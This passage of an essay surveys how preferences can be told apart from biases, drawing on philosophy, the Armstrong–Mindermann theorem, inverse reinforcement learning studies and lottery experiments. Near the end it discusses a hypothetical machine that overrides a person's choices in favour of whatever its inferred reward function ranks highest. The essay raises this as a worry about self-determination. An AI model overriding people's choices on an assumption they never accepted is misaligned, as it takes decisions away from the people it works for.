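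Ruth could compare three ways of ranking her breakfasts. One always puts porridge first, another always puts bacon first, and the third puts bacon first on Sundays and porridge first on other days.

| | If she goes by discipline | If she goes by spontaneity |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Always porridge | Always bacon |
| Second | Mixed | Mixed |
| Worst | Always bacon | Always porridge |

Asking only which ranking she endorses most would produce a deadlock. The full table shows that the mixed ranking is never the worst, which is a good reason for her to consider it. But that doesn't prove the mixed ranking is right, since porridge every day is still best for discipline and bacon is still best for spontaneity. If she cares much more about one of these values, a compromise may give too much weight to the other.

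Going up a level doesn't make consistency easier either. Three breakfasts can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can themselves be ranked in 720 ways, so Ruth has far more ways to be inconsistent. If several concerns bear on the choice between rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to them just as it did to her Sundays.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Endorsement can also go wrong when nothing needs resolving. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off to turn him in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, he says white. He feels he has done wrong, but thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest.

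Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's decision about whether to turn Jim in as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. In a passage that the newsletter Here Was One reproduces, Bennett points out that the only principles Huck has met are those of rural Missouri, where owning a slave is like owning anything else. Huck hasn't thought to question them, so turning Jim in seems clearly right to him.

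If a bias is a tendency the person doesn't endorse, Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim is a bias and his wish to return Jim to his owner is not. Almost everyone now would say this is backwards. Huck is wrong to endorse the wish, and he would be wrong even if he felt no sympathy for Jim.

In Bennett's other main example, principle overrides sympathy. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi SS, thought his men should feel the horror of mass murder and carry it out regardless. Bennett concludes that people should keep their principles, which guide them when sympathy fails, but should also reconsider those principles when they conflict with sympathy. A feeling that someone doesn't endorse may therefore be evidence against a principle they do endorse.

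Someone could defend endorsement by saying that Huck doesn't endorse slavery, because he only absorbed it from the people around him. Watson's account gives this some support, since he says that a person who learned to think divorce wicked may go on feeling guilty about it after she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Her aversion is then left over from her upbringing and isn't one of her values. But Huck still accepts the principle and would defend it if someone asked him in a cool moment. Ruling it out because he learned it from others would also rule out most of what decent people value.

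Bennett and later philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. According to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), Bennett thought that acting on sympathy against one's morality is irrational, even if the result is good. James Montmarquet argued that Huck isn't praiseworthy, because he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects Montmarquet's claim.

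The philosopher Nomy Arpaly goes further and denies that such a person must be irrational. Her 2000 paper "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" describes Emily, who has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily becomes restless and unhappy in the programme and one day leaves. She thinks she is giving in to a whim, but her unhappiness was a response to good evidence that the work didn't suit her. Arpaly argues that leaving was more rational than staying would have been, even though Emily judged it best to stay. Arpaly sees Huck similarly. In his time with Jim, Huck has noticed much that shows Jim to be a person like himself, and he acts on it without ever turning it into a principle.

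Emily is a harder case than Huck for those who rely on endorsement. They can say that Huck is wrong by an independent moral standard, and that endorsement only prevents a preference from being an error by the person's own standards. That reply is harder to make about Emily, because her endorsed plan goes against her own interests and evidence. Her explicit judgment is the mistaken part of what she has to go on.

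Neither case gives much support to Armstrong's argument, because Huck is mistaken given the facts about Jim, and Emily given the facts about chemistry, whether or not anyone resolves their preferences.

### Putting the contradiction to the person

Armstrong suggested using people's judgment more directly in an addition to his 2019 research agenda. When two of a person's preferences clash, someone explains the contradiction to her in a brief hypothetical question and asks for her verdict. They then ask again with different wordings, in a different order, or with more of the arguments. If her verdicts mostly agree once she has heard the relevant points, Armstrong treats the verdict they share as a strong candidate for her "true" rational resolution. If they change with small differences in the questioning, he considers her preference much weaker.

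He expects people like himself to agree that the expected number of lives saved should outweigh most other considerations in medicine. He expects their answers about population ethics, such as whether a larger population of less happy people is better, to vary widely.

Suppose we describe Ruth's breakfast conflict to her in twenty different ways. If she chooses porridge eighteen times, that is decent evidence that she wants to put slimness first. If she chooses porridge eleven times and bacon nine, Armstrong's rule would give her verdict little weight. That seems right about the verdict, but it doesn't mean her preferences are weak, since people also waver when both options matter a great deal to them. It could help to ask whether she would mind letting a coin decide. Someone who barely cares would happily let it, while someone torn between two careers might be appalled.

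Stable answers don't prove a verdict correct either. Huck has heard only one side, so he might answer all twenty wordings of the question by saying he ought to turn Jim in. Armstrong's condition that the person has heard most of the relevant arguments helps, but someone has to decide which arguments are relevant, and Huck's neighbours would have left out the important ones.

Armstrong also suggests asking whether a feature of a situation should affect a decision, because many people think their implicit racial biases shouldn't. The question would probably work as intended with most people today, but it could do harm with Huck, who might answer that his fondness for Jim shouldn't count and that ownership should.

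The proposal has one protection against this. Armstrong lets a person's considered verdicts dominate her other preferences only if she puts great weight on her own rationality. He notes that people don't always change their minds just because they can't find the flaw in an argument, and he doesn't think they should, especially if they aren't good at finding flaws. Huck can't answer his conscience, but he stops trusting moral reasoning altogether. A method that took this into account would leave his sympathy some weight, though it would remove that weight if he were more confident in his reasoning.

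### Which side observers call the true self

A designer could skip the questions and judge which side of the conflict represents the real Ruth. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgments about others, and their results should worry the designer.

In 2011 the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Knobe discussed Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who urged gay people to resist their desires but had the same desires himself. According to The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe thought people's views about which side was the real Pierpont would depend on whether they considered a gay life valuable.

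Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested the general idea. In their first study, 130 people read about changes in the behaviour of characters very unlike themselves, such as a deadbeat father. They said whether the new behaviour came from the character's true self (the deepest, most essential part of him), his surface self (what he had learned from society or other people), or neither. They were more likely to choose the true self when the change was for the better. The second study, with 201 people, used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Each group tended to see more of the true self in changes that fitted its own values.

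The third study came closest to Ruth's situation, because it described a person whose beliefs and feelings conflicted. Observers tended to identify his true self with whichever one they saw as the source of good behaviour, rather than consistently favouring beliefs or feelings. On Frankfurt's account, they should have looked at which desire the person himself endorsed.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans recruited online and found the same patterns. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside.

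| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse change, choice between selves | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Better or worse change, rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first effect shrank by about half but is still large. The political effect grew almost ninefold, which is harder to interpret because Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale, offered more political categories, and couldn't fully reproduce some of the original figures from the published statistics. The direction of the political effect is therefore more certain than its size.

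FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Lee and Feldman's replication as the only one and records it as successful. Other researchers have tested the idea with different designs. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* found the tendency even among misanthropes, and in three cultures that emphasise ties between people. But Lee and Feldman repeated only the first two studies, which were about people who had changed over time, so there is less evidence about someone who has two conflicting desires at once.

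These findings may also explain part of the appeal of the philosophers' examples. Most readers approve of giving up drugs, so they readily accept that the unwilling addict's real self wants to abstain. Most also approve of protecting Jim, so they place the real Huck in his sympathy, although Huck sides with his conscience. Protecting Jim was right because of what slavery would do to him, whichever part of Huck is his real self.

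A third party who resolves Ruth's preferences by looking for her true self is therefore likely to find his own values there. A dietitian might see the real Ruth in her discipline, and a chef might see her in her enjoyment of food. The same problem affects more ordinary questions, such as what a person values and whether she has shown weakness of will. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments that link people's answers to these questions to their beliefs about the true self. An observer who calls Ruth's choice of bacon a lapse may only be expressing his own preference for porridge.

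The designer can check for this by asking people with opposite views about food to judge the same description of Ruth. If they disagree about which preference is really hers, their answers are poor evidence that either preference is a bias. Both groups might also be wrong to pick just one. In a reply to Knobe quoted by The Dish, the writer Noah Millman thought that from Pierpont's own point of view, the real Pierpont was the one in conflict, because the desires and the repression both came from him.

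## Whether biases can be identified before preferences are resolved

A designer who doesn't trust onlookers to find the real Ruth could try to work from her behaviour instead. If he could list her biases before settling on her reward function, her liking for bacon would either be on the list or not, and later resolving the conflict in favour of porridge wouldn't add it. In 2018 Armstrong and the computer scientist Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to produce such a list. The designer also needs normative assumptions, so whether he can identify her biases first depends largely on whether the assumptions people already share are enough.

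### Five explanations of one breakfast

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into a reward function and a planner, as Armstrong does in his formal definition of bias. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function explain her if together they produce her policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise.

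Suppose Ruth orders porridge when she chooses the evening before, and takes bacon when she chooses in the morning. At least five pairs explain this:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Reward she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for porridge in the evening and bacon in the morning, 0 otherwise | Picks the higher reward | 0 |
| No reward | 0 for everything | Picks porridge in the evening and bacon in the morning, whatever the rewards | 0 |
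| Working against herself | −1 for porridge in the evening and bacon in the morning, 0 otherwise | Picks the lower reward | 2 |
| Weak-willed | 1 for porridge, 0 for bacon, at both times | Picks the higher reward in the evening and the lower one in the morning | 1 |
| Over-cautious | 1 for bacon, 0 for porridge, at both times | Picks the lower reward in the evening and the higher one in the morning | 1 |

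The last column totals how far her two choices fall short of the best available, which is one way to measure bias in the relative sense. Mindermann and Armstrong call explanations like the first three degenerate. Most people would offer one of the last two, which differ on whether her mistake is choosing the bacon or the porridge.

Watching Ruth for longer wouldn't help, because all five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. More generally, the theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Ruth's breakfasts are therefore consistent with any reward function, including one that rewards only eating cold toast.

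Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Multiplying all of Ruth's rewards by ten, for example, changes neither her choices nor her preferences. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. This one remains because the observer doesn't know how rational Ruth is. It could also lead a machine to serve her badly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result which implies that, whatever a machine does for her, its shortfall under some reward function consistent with her behaviour is at least half the worst possible.

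### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Many theories fit any body of evidence, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work here. It measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains Ruth yields her policy with one short extra instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
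2. The degenerate pairs need only a few instructions beyond the policy. For the rational explanation, these are "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" and "pick the highest reward".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of her behaviour.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each bias. For example, experiments found that irrelevant digits influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need the size of each bias in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer, since nobody has formally defined what makes an explanation sensible.

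They don't need the conjecture for what may be the most worrying case. If we reverse both the correct planner and the correct reward function, whatever they are, the person now wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans in the opposite way. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program is longer by only a couple of minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish Ruth's values from their opposite.

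A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation of Ruth is a single symbol, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language that can express basic operations, such as picking the highest number, in short programs. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Penalising only complicated planners or only complicated reward functions doesn't help either, because the rational explanation has a very simple planner and the no-reward explanation has the simplest possible reward function.

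Armstrong later gave a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, so some of that information must come from a source other than behaviour. One reader objected that behaviour also contains a great deal of information. It does, but assuming that she has no biases and always does what she wants would explain all of it.

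### Three prices for chocolate

People nonetheless distinguish biases from preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* gives three cases in which the price someone will pay for chocolates changes with one detail:

- She has just considered paying the last two digits of her social security number, and offers more if the digits are high.
- She offers less if the seller is very rude.
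- She offers more if the chocolates are delicious than if they are disgusting.

The first is an example of anchoring, which psychologists have tested in experiments. The other two are Armstrong's predictions. All three have the same form, but he expects almost everyone to call the first a bias and the last a taste. He expects people to disagree about the rude seller, because rudeness doesn't affect the chocolate but does seem a fair reason to buy elsewhere.

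*Normative assumptions* changes the seller's case so that the whole exchange, insults included, will be broadcast to the world. Paying less after an insult then looks rational, because the buyer's reputation is at stake. The paper concludes that rationality is largely a theory about what shouldn't matter.

A reader of that post extended the point to money pumps. Someone who enjoyed trading in circles could pay to do so, as other people pay to see a film. Likewise, someone who liked paying prices close to numbers she had just heard would be getting what she wanted. Anchoring is therefore a bias only because people don't have that preference, and nobody could learn that from their purchases alone.

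### What the person's self-model leaves out

Armstrong has also suggested how to separate the cases by looking inside the person. Suppose a man will pay £1 or £3 for a chocolate bar, depending on a film he has just watched. In one version of the film, a character spins a wheel that sets a price of £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar, which either contains nuts or doesn't. The man pays £3 if he saw £100 or nuts, and £1 otherwise.

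The model divides his mind into a modeller, which represents the decision he faces, and an assessor, which puts a price on it. Both receive everything he sees.

| | What the modeller passes on | What else influences the assessor | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | "How much is a chocolate bar worth?" | The number on the wheel | £1 or £3 |
| Nuts | The same question, and whether the bar has nuts | Nothing that changes the price | £1 or £3 |

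Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that anything the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to the man's reward function. This makes the wheel's influence a bias, and his liking for nuts probably a preference. An imaginary creature could behave identically but have a modeller that passes on the wheel's number and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, its response to the wheel would be a preference and its response to nuts would be a bias. Armstrong accepts this, but wouldn't call the creature human.

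In a later version, the man also predicts his own choices. If he predicts that he will pay the same whatever the wheel shows, he is wrong about his behaviour, but his prediction may be a better guide to his values than his behaviour. The evidence is stronger if he looks away from the wheel whenever he knows about its effect, because he is then opposing the influence himself.

The appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows why it matters how a decision is made internally. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls rather than folds. She might want his money and think, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably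 lose. These two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could inspect it to see which estimate it used, but would have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" means what it seems to mean. Identifying the corresponding parts of a human brain would be much harder.

Arpaly's example of Emily, a chemistry student, is another reason not to rely on the self-model. Emily didn't regard her unhappiness as a reason to leave, so Armstrong's assumption would treat its influence as a bias. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If a buyer deliberately considers the seller's race when deciding what to pay, his modeller passes that information on, so his prejudice would count as a preference. The model works well for anchoring because people would approve of leaving the number out if they thought about it.

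### How many assumptions people share

Mindermann and Armstrong think it may still be possible to infer preferences. People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A designer could perhaps identify a few of these, give them to a machine, and let it learn the rest from behaviour.

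*Normative assumptions* suggests starting with regret. When someone says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", people take this as evidence that she planned badly and wasn't just unlucky. It also suggests using the stories people tell about themselves, which usually involve a few broad concerns, such as shame or honour, and treat small isolated preferences as quirks. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong considers telling a machine that already understands human concepts to read a collection of psychology research and "take it as roughly true". When asked whether he would reach the right assumptions if he tried this himself, he said no, but he thought it would come much closer than other approaches.

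Anchoring is the best evidence for this programme. Armstrong says he has never heard anyone argue that people really value paying prices that are close to random numbers. This is only his impression, but it is hard to imagine a survey finding otherwise.

However, agreement about anchoring doesn't show how much people agree about other cases, and the evidence Mindermann and Armstrong collect is less encouraging. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox are rational. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. So when someone divides Ruth's behaviour into preferences and biases, the result may reflect his own culture and how the question was asked, as well as facts about her.

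Designers already use such assumptions. Reward models trained on people's comparisons usually include one number for how consistently people choose the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering that number where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgment, so that those comparisons count for less. This is sensible if the designer knows where the biases are, but he can't learn that from the comparisons without some further assumption.

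### Inferring the preference and the bias together

Before the theorem appeared, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) described a program that inferred preferences and some kinds of bias together. The program took as input the route a simulated person walked through a grid of streets to find lunch. It calculated how likely that route was under each combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, then used Bayes' rule to find the most probable combinations.

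In one example, a walker heading for a vegetarian café passes a donut shop and goes in. This makes sense for a hyperbolic discounter who didn't foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop, which suggests that she did foresee the temptation.

The most interesting test had three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, although counting her choices alone would favor donuts. Temptation could explain the donut lunches better than chance could explain her taking the long way round to the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café.

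This was an early demonstration that a program can find a preference other than the one a person follows most often. But the people were almost evenly divided, and the reported margin of error, 7 percentage points, includes an even split. The program was also built on the normative assumption that the walker's real preference was the one without discounting, so it could never have identified a sudden wish for a donut as what she valued. Evans and colleagues tested the program against people's judgments and said that finding another standard was a priority.

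Their program could consider only the biases they had described to it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried instead to learn from data how an agent plans. They simulated agents moving through small mazes with good and bad squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to infer how each kind of agent planned and what its goals were. They then measured what share of the maximum possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

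| What the method assumed | Average share of the greatest possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The agent is rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| The agent's goals are known in some mazes | 89.5% |
| Nothing about goals or rationality, in one version | 2.6% |

Another method started the network as a rational planner and let it adjust. It earned about 85% or 86%, depending on the training procedure. So learning the biases beat assuming the wrong ones, as long as the method had some information about the agent's goals or rationality. All the methods also assumed that an agent planned the same way in similar mazes.

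The bottom row is an example of the theorem in practice. That version predicted the agents' moves in new mazes better than any of the others. For the perfectly rational agent, it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the next best method. A designer who judged the versions by their predictions would therefore have chosen this one, even though the goals it inferred were almost useless.

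Shah and colleagues also found that the networks of the time did much worse because they planned imprecisely. With an exact model of the perfectly rational agent, the inferred goals earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Better networks should narrow that gap, but they wouldn't remove the need for assumptions, because the theorem applies even when the observer can predict the person perfectly.

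### What the newer results add

Later work has found similar limits under much narrower assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount the future non-exponentially, including hyperbolically. They proved that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its reward function to determine which actions would be best for it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, without further restrictions, many combinations of preferences and beliefs explain the same choices. It adds that a known reward can help reveal a person's beliefs, as when a player simply wants to win.

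Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers choices between two options by someone with limited attention. In his model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option equals a default tendency plus attention multiplied by the difference in value. Suppose Ruth chooses bacon over porridge 73% of the time, which makes the logarithm 1. Any of these would explain it:

| Default towards bacon | Attention | Value of bacon minus value of porridge |
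|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

She may slightly prefer bacon, or love it but hardly pay attention to the menu, or prefer porridge but have a habit of saying "bacon". Observing more choices of the same kind would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Other kinds of evidence, such as response times, can help. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but response times revealed more. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, this task had correct answers known in advance, unlike Ruth's choice of breakfast.

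Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can detect biased perception. Suppose a café serves a good breakfast half the time, and Ruth mistakes 40% of its bad breakfasts for good ones. To her, 70% of its breakfasts seem good. Someone with accurate perception would have the same experience at a café where 70% of the breakfasts really were good. If the two customers start with the same expectations and choose in the same way, they will return equally often. An observer who sees only where they eat can only guess which one is biased.

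The result is more hopeful for confirmation bias, in which a confident person discounts evidence against her belief. The observer can make her chosen option fail repeatedly. A person without the bias soon gives that option up, while a biased person keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures almost completely separated the two types. Biechy and colleagues say that even this would be far too disruptive for real users, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

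The test also assumes that the biased person wants what the unbiased person wants but misperceives the results. If Ruth kept going back to a failing café because her friend Anna owned it, the test would classify her loyalty as confirmation bias. The researchers acknowledge that habits, changing goals and other motives may also explain human choices, and that their guarantees hold only within their model.

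### Where shared judgment gives no verdict

These methods are most convincing when the error concerns something other than what the person ultimately wants. She may misjudge a probability, misread a menu or let a random number, such as her social security number, affect what she pays for chocolate. Nearly everyone would agree on how to correct these errors, so a designer can mark them as biases before resolving any of her preferences. This limits Armstrong's claim that we should settle what Ruth wants before we identify her biases.

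Ruth's liking for bacon isn't on that list. She knows what bacon tastes like and what it does to her figure, and she considers both when she thinks about breakfast. By Armstrong's assumption about self-models, her pleasure and her wish to be slim both count as values. Regret doesn't separate them, because she would regret giving up either one. Assuming that she is nearly rational doesn't separate them either if she wants the same breakfast in the evening and the morning, because she makes one mistake whether she is weak-willed or over-cautious.

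The designer could add an assumption that favours one side, such as that plans show what people really want and impulses don't. Evans and colleagues' program would then attribute the bacon to temptation, and the designer could call it a bias before calculating any reward function. But he would already have resolved the conflict by choosing the assumption. Someone who assumed people plan too cautiously could use the same program, with a different planner, to reach the opposite conclusion. *Normative assumptions* says that people's values and their stories about themselves are inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

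The choice matters because a machine may act on it. Another appendix to Mindermann and Armstrong's paper considers a machine that can override a person's choices. If the machine models the person as less than fully rational, then by its own measure it can always gain by making them choose what its reward function ranks highest. Mindermann and Armstrong note that their formal model doesn't yet include ideas such as self-determination. Overriding a choice affected by anchoring might save someone a few pounds on chocolate, but overriding Ruth's choice would remove one of two things she wants to keep, based on an assumption she has never accepted.

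## What people do when shown their own contradictions

A designer who doesn't want to impose his own assumption on Ruth could do as Armstrong suggested and show her the contradiction. Economists and psychologists have done this with volunteers since the 1960s, mostly using lotteries. If a volunteer understands the contradiction and disowns one of her choices, that choice was probably an error by her own standards. If she understands it but stands by both choices, the designer needs some independent standard before he can call either one an error.

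Volunteers do both, and how often they do each depends a lot on how the experimenter presents the clash.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) gave people decisions designed to tempt them into breaking the rules of rational choice, then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Conversation is a good way to find out whether someone has understood a rule, but it is awkward to keep disagreeing with an expert in person.

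Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead, in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). They gave 29 people imaginary choices like the ones Allais put to Savage. The axiom is Savage's rule that people should ignore any outcome they would get whichever option they chose. Participants who had broken the rule then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common response.

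That was a small sample with no money at stake. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and paid them according to one of their choices, picked at random. The instructions said that the arguments came from "some economists" and that nobody had to follow them.

| First choices | Argument they read | Number who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule (60 people) | For following it | 32 (53%) |
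| Followed the rule (87 people) | For breaking it | 33 (38%) |

The two groups of switchers almost cancelled out, so 60 people broke the rule before the arguments and 61 afterwards. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern, which favours certainty, and the opposite pattern, which hardly anyone defends. But after the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. People mostly gave up violations they had no reason for, while many kept or adopted the ones they could justify. The experiment made this outcome more likely, because no one read an argument for the opposite pattern.

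### Choosing a rule before breaking it

People may treat an economist's argument as a correction. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by having participants choose their own rules first, so that any clash would be between two of their own decisions. The participants were 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The experiment had three parts:

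1. Participants saw six rules, which the researchers had drawn as patterns of coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves.
2. They chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers took these from earlier studies in which many people had broken the rules.
3. They saw each case in which they had broken a rule they had picked, with a note that the rule would have chosen differently. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

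Any of these decisions could determine what a participant was paid. On average, about 85% of participants picked each rule, but picking a rule didn't make them more likely to follow it. Participants broke rules they had picked 30% of the time and rules they hadn't picked 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In 47% of the 468 violations, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13% and left the clash as it was in 37%. The results differed greatly between rules:

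| Rule | Violations | Changed the lotteries | Dropped the rule | Left the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that two lotteries share, even if that part changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
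| Take the lottery with the better chances of winning more | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Participants corrected violations of the last rule least often, even though it was the most popular of the six and it is hard to see why anyone would reject it. This is probably because many of them couldn't see how they had broken it. The bottom three rules all involve mixing lotteries, and Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people objected to these rules or found them hard to apply.

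Tiredness may also explain why people left some clashes alone. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule. They left 33% of clashes alone at the first chance to revise their choices for a given rule and 65% at the last.

The first two rows are better evidence that people disown some of their choices, but the transitivity row is more relevant to cycles like the one in Ruth's Sundays. Participants restored a consistent order in about 27 of the 41 cases and dropped the rule in only two. This suggests that they didn't want cyclic preferences, but, like the money pump, it doesn't show which preference in the cycle was the mistake.

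Some of the people who changed neither the rule nor the choice that broke it may, like Ruth, have endorsed both. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention the view of the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a preference for a rule can naturally conflict with a preference in a particular case, and that a person doesn't generally have to abandon either.

### Obeying a nonsense rule

To check whether participants were following any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity said that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. Only about 11% of participants picked such rules. When their lottery choices later broke one, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their lottery choices to obey it in 20%. So participants probably made some of the revisions in the main experiment just to obey a rule, but they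 did distinguish the original rules from their opposites.

A shorter online experiment with 500 people was less reassuring. It tested only the rule about mixing both lotteries with a third, along with the opposite rule. 75% of people picked the sensible rule and 25% picked its opposite.

| Rule | Changed the lotteries | Dropped the rule | Left the clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rule | 31% | 24% | 40% |
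| Its opposite | 31% | 22% | 41% |

People who had picked the nonsense rule changed their choices to fit it just as often. They may have been the least attentive participants, since people who answered fewer comprehension questions correctly were more likely to pick it. But for this rule at least, we can't take a revision as a sign that someone has discovered a mistake.

Participants also took a test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. When people with below-average scores broke the sensible rule, they changed their lottery choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores did so in 27% and 30% of cases. If revisions came mainly from careful thought, we would expect the higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the rule less often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations. One participant said that the choices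 that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to follow the rule. This participant seems to have been using the rule to settle close decisions more than correcting errors.

Researchers can also show people a contradiction without mentioning a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe a survey by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball in which people made decisions about retirement savings that were presented in different ways. The researchers then pointed out where people's answers were inconsistent. For example, a 50% chance of winning a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of the prize, but someone may value the two differently. On average, people revised their answers towards consistency. But as with the labels on Ruth's bacon, this kind of contradiction is easy to give up, because the person has two attitudes to one thing rather than wanting two different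 things.

### A redesigned test

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules, because any sensible rule looks attractive next to a nonsensical one. The design also gave participants no hint of why someone might want to break a rule, and it asked for revisions only from people who had picked a rule.

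They ran a similar experiment with 237 people at the University of Bonn, using four of the rules and leaving out the nonsense ones. They called a rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". Everyone could revise everything, whether or not there was a clash, and saw all their choices relating to a rule together. The lotteries also showed what each option would pay for every number the computer might draw, as in this example:

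| | 18% of the numbers | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only a 38% chance. Choosing B therefore breaks the rule about taking the better chances. But someone who chooses A has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that B would have paid €30, while someone who chooses B can miss out on at most €21. A person who hates regret might therefore want B even though they understand the odds.

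Without nonsense rules for comparison, 40% to 83% of participants picked each rule, depending on the rule, compared with 82% to 90% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that met one of these definitions, 167 were intentional and 73 were mistakes. The researchers could classify almost half of the participants individually, and 52% of those had intentionally broken at least one rule.

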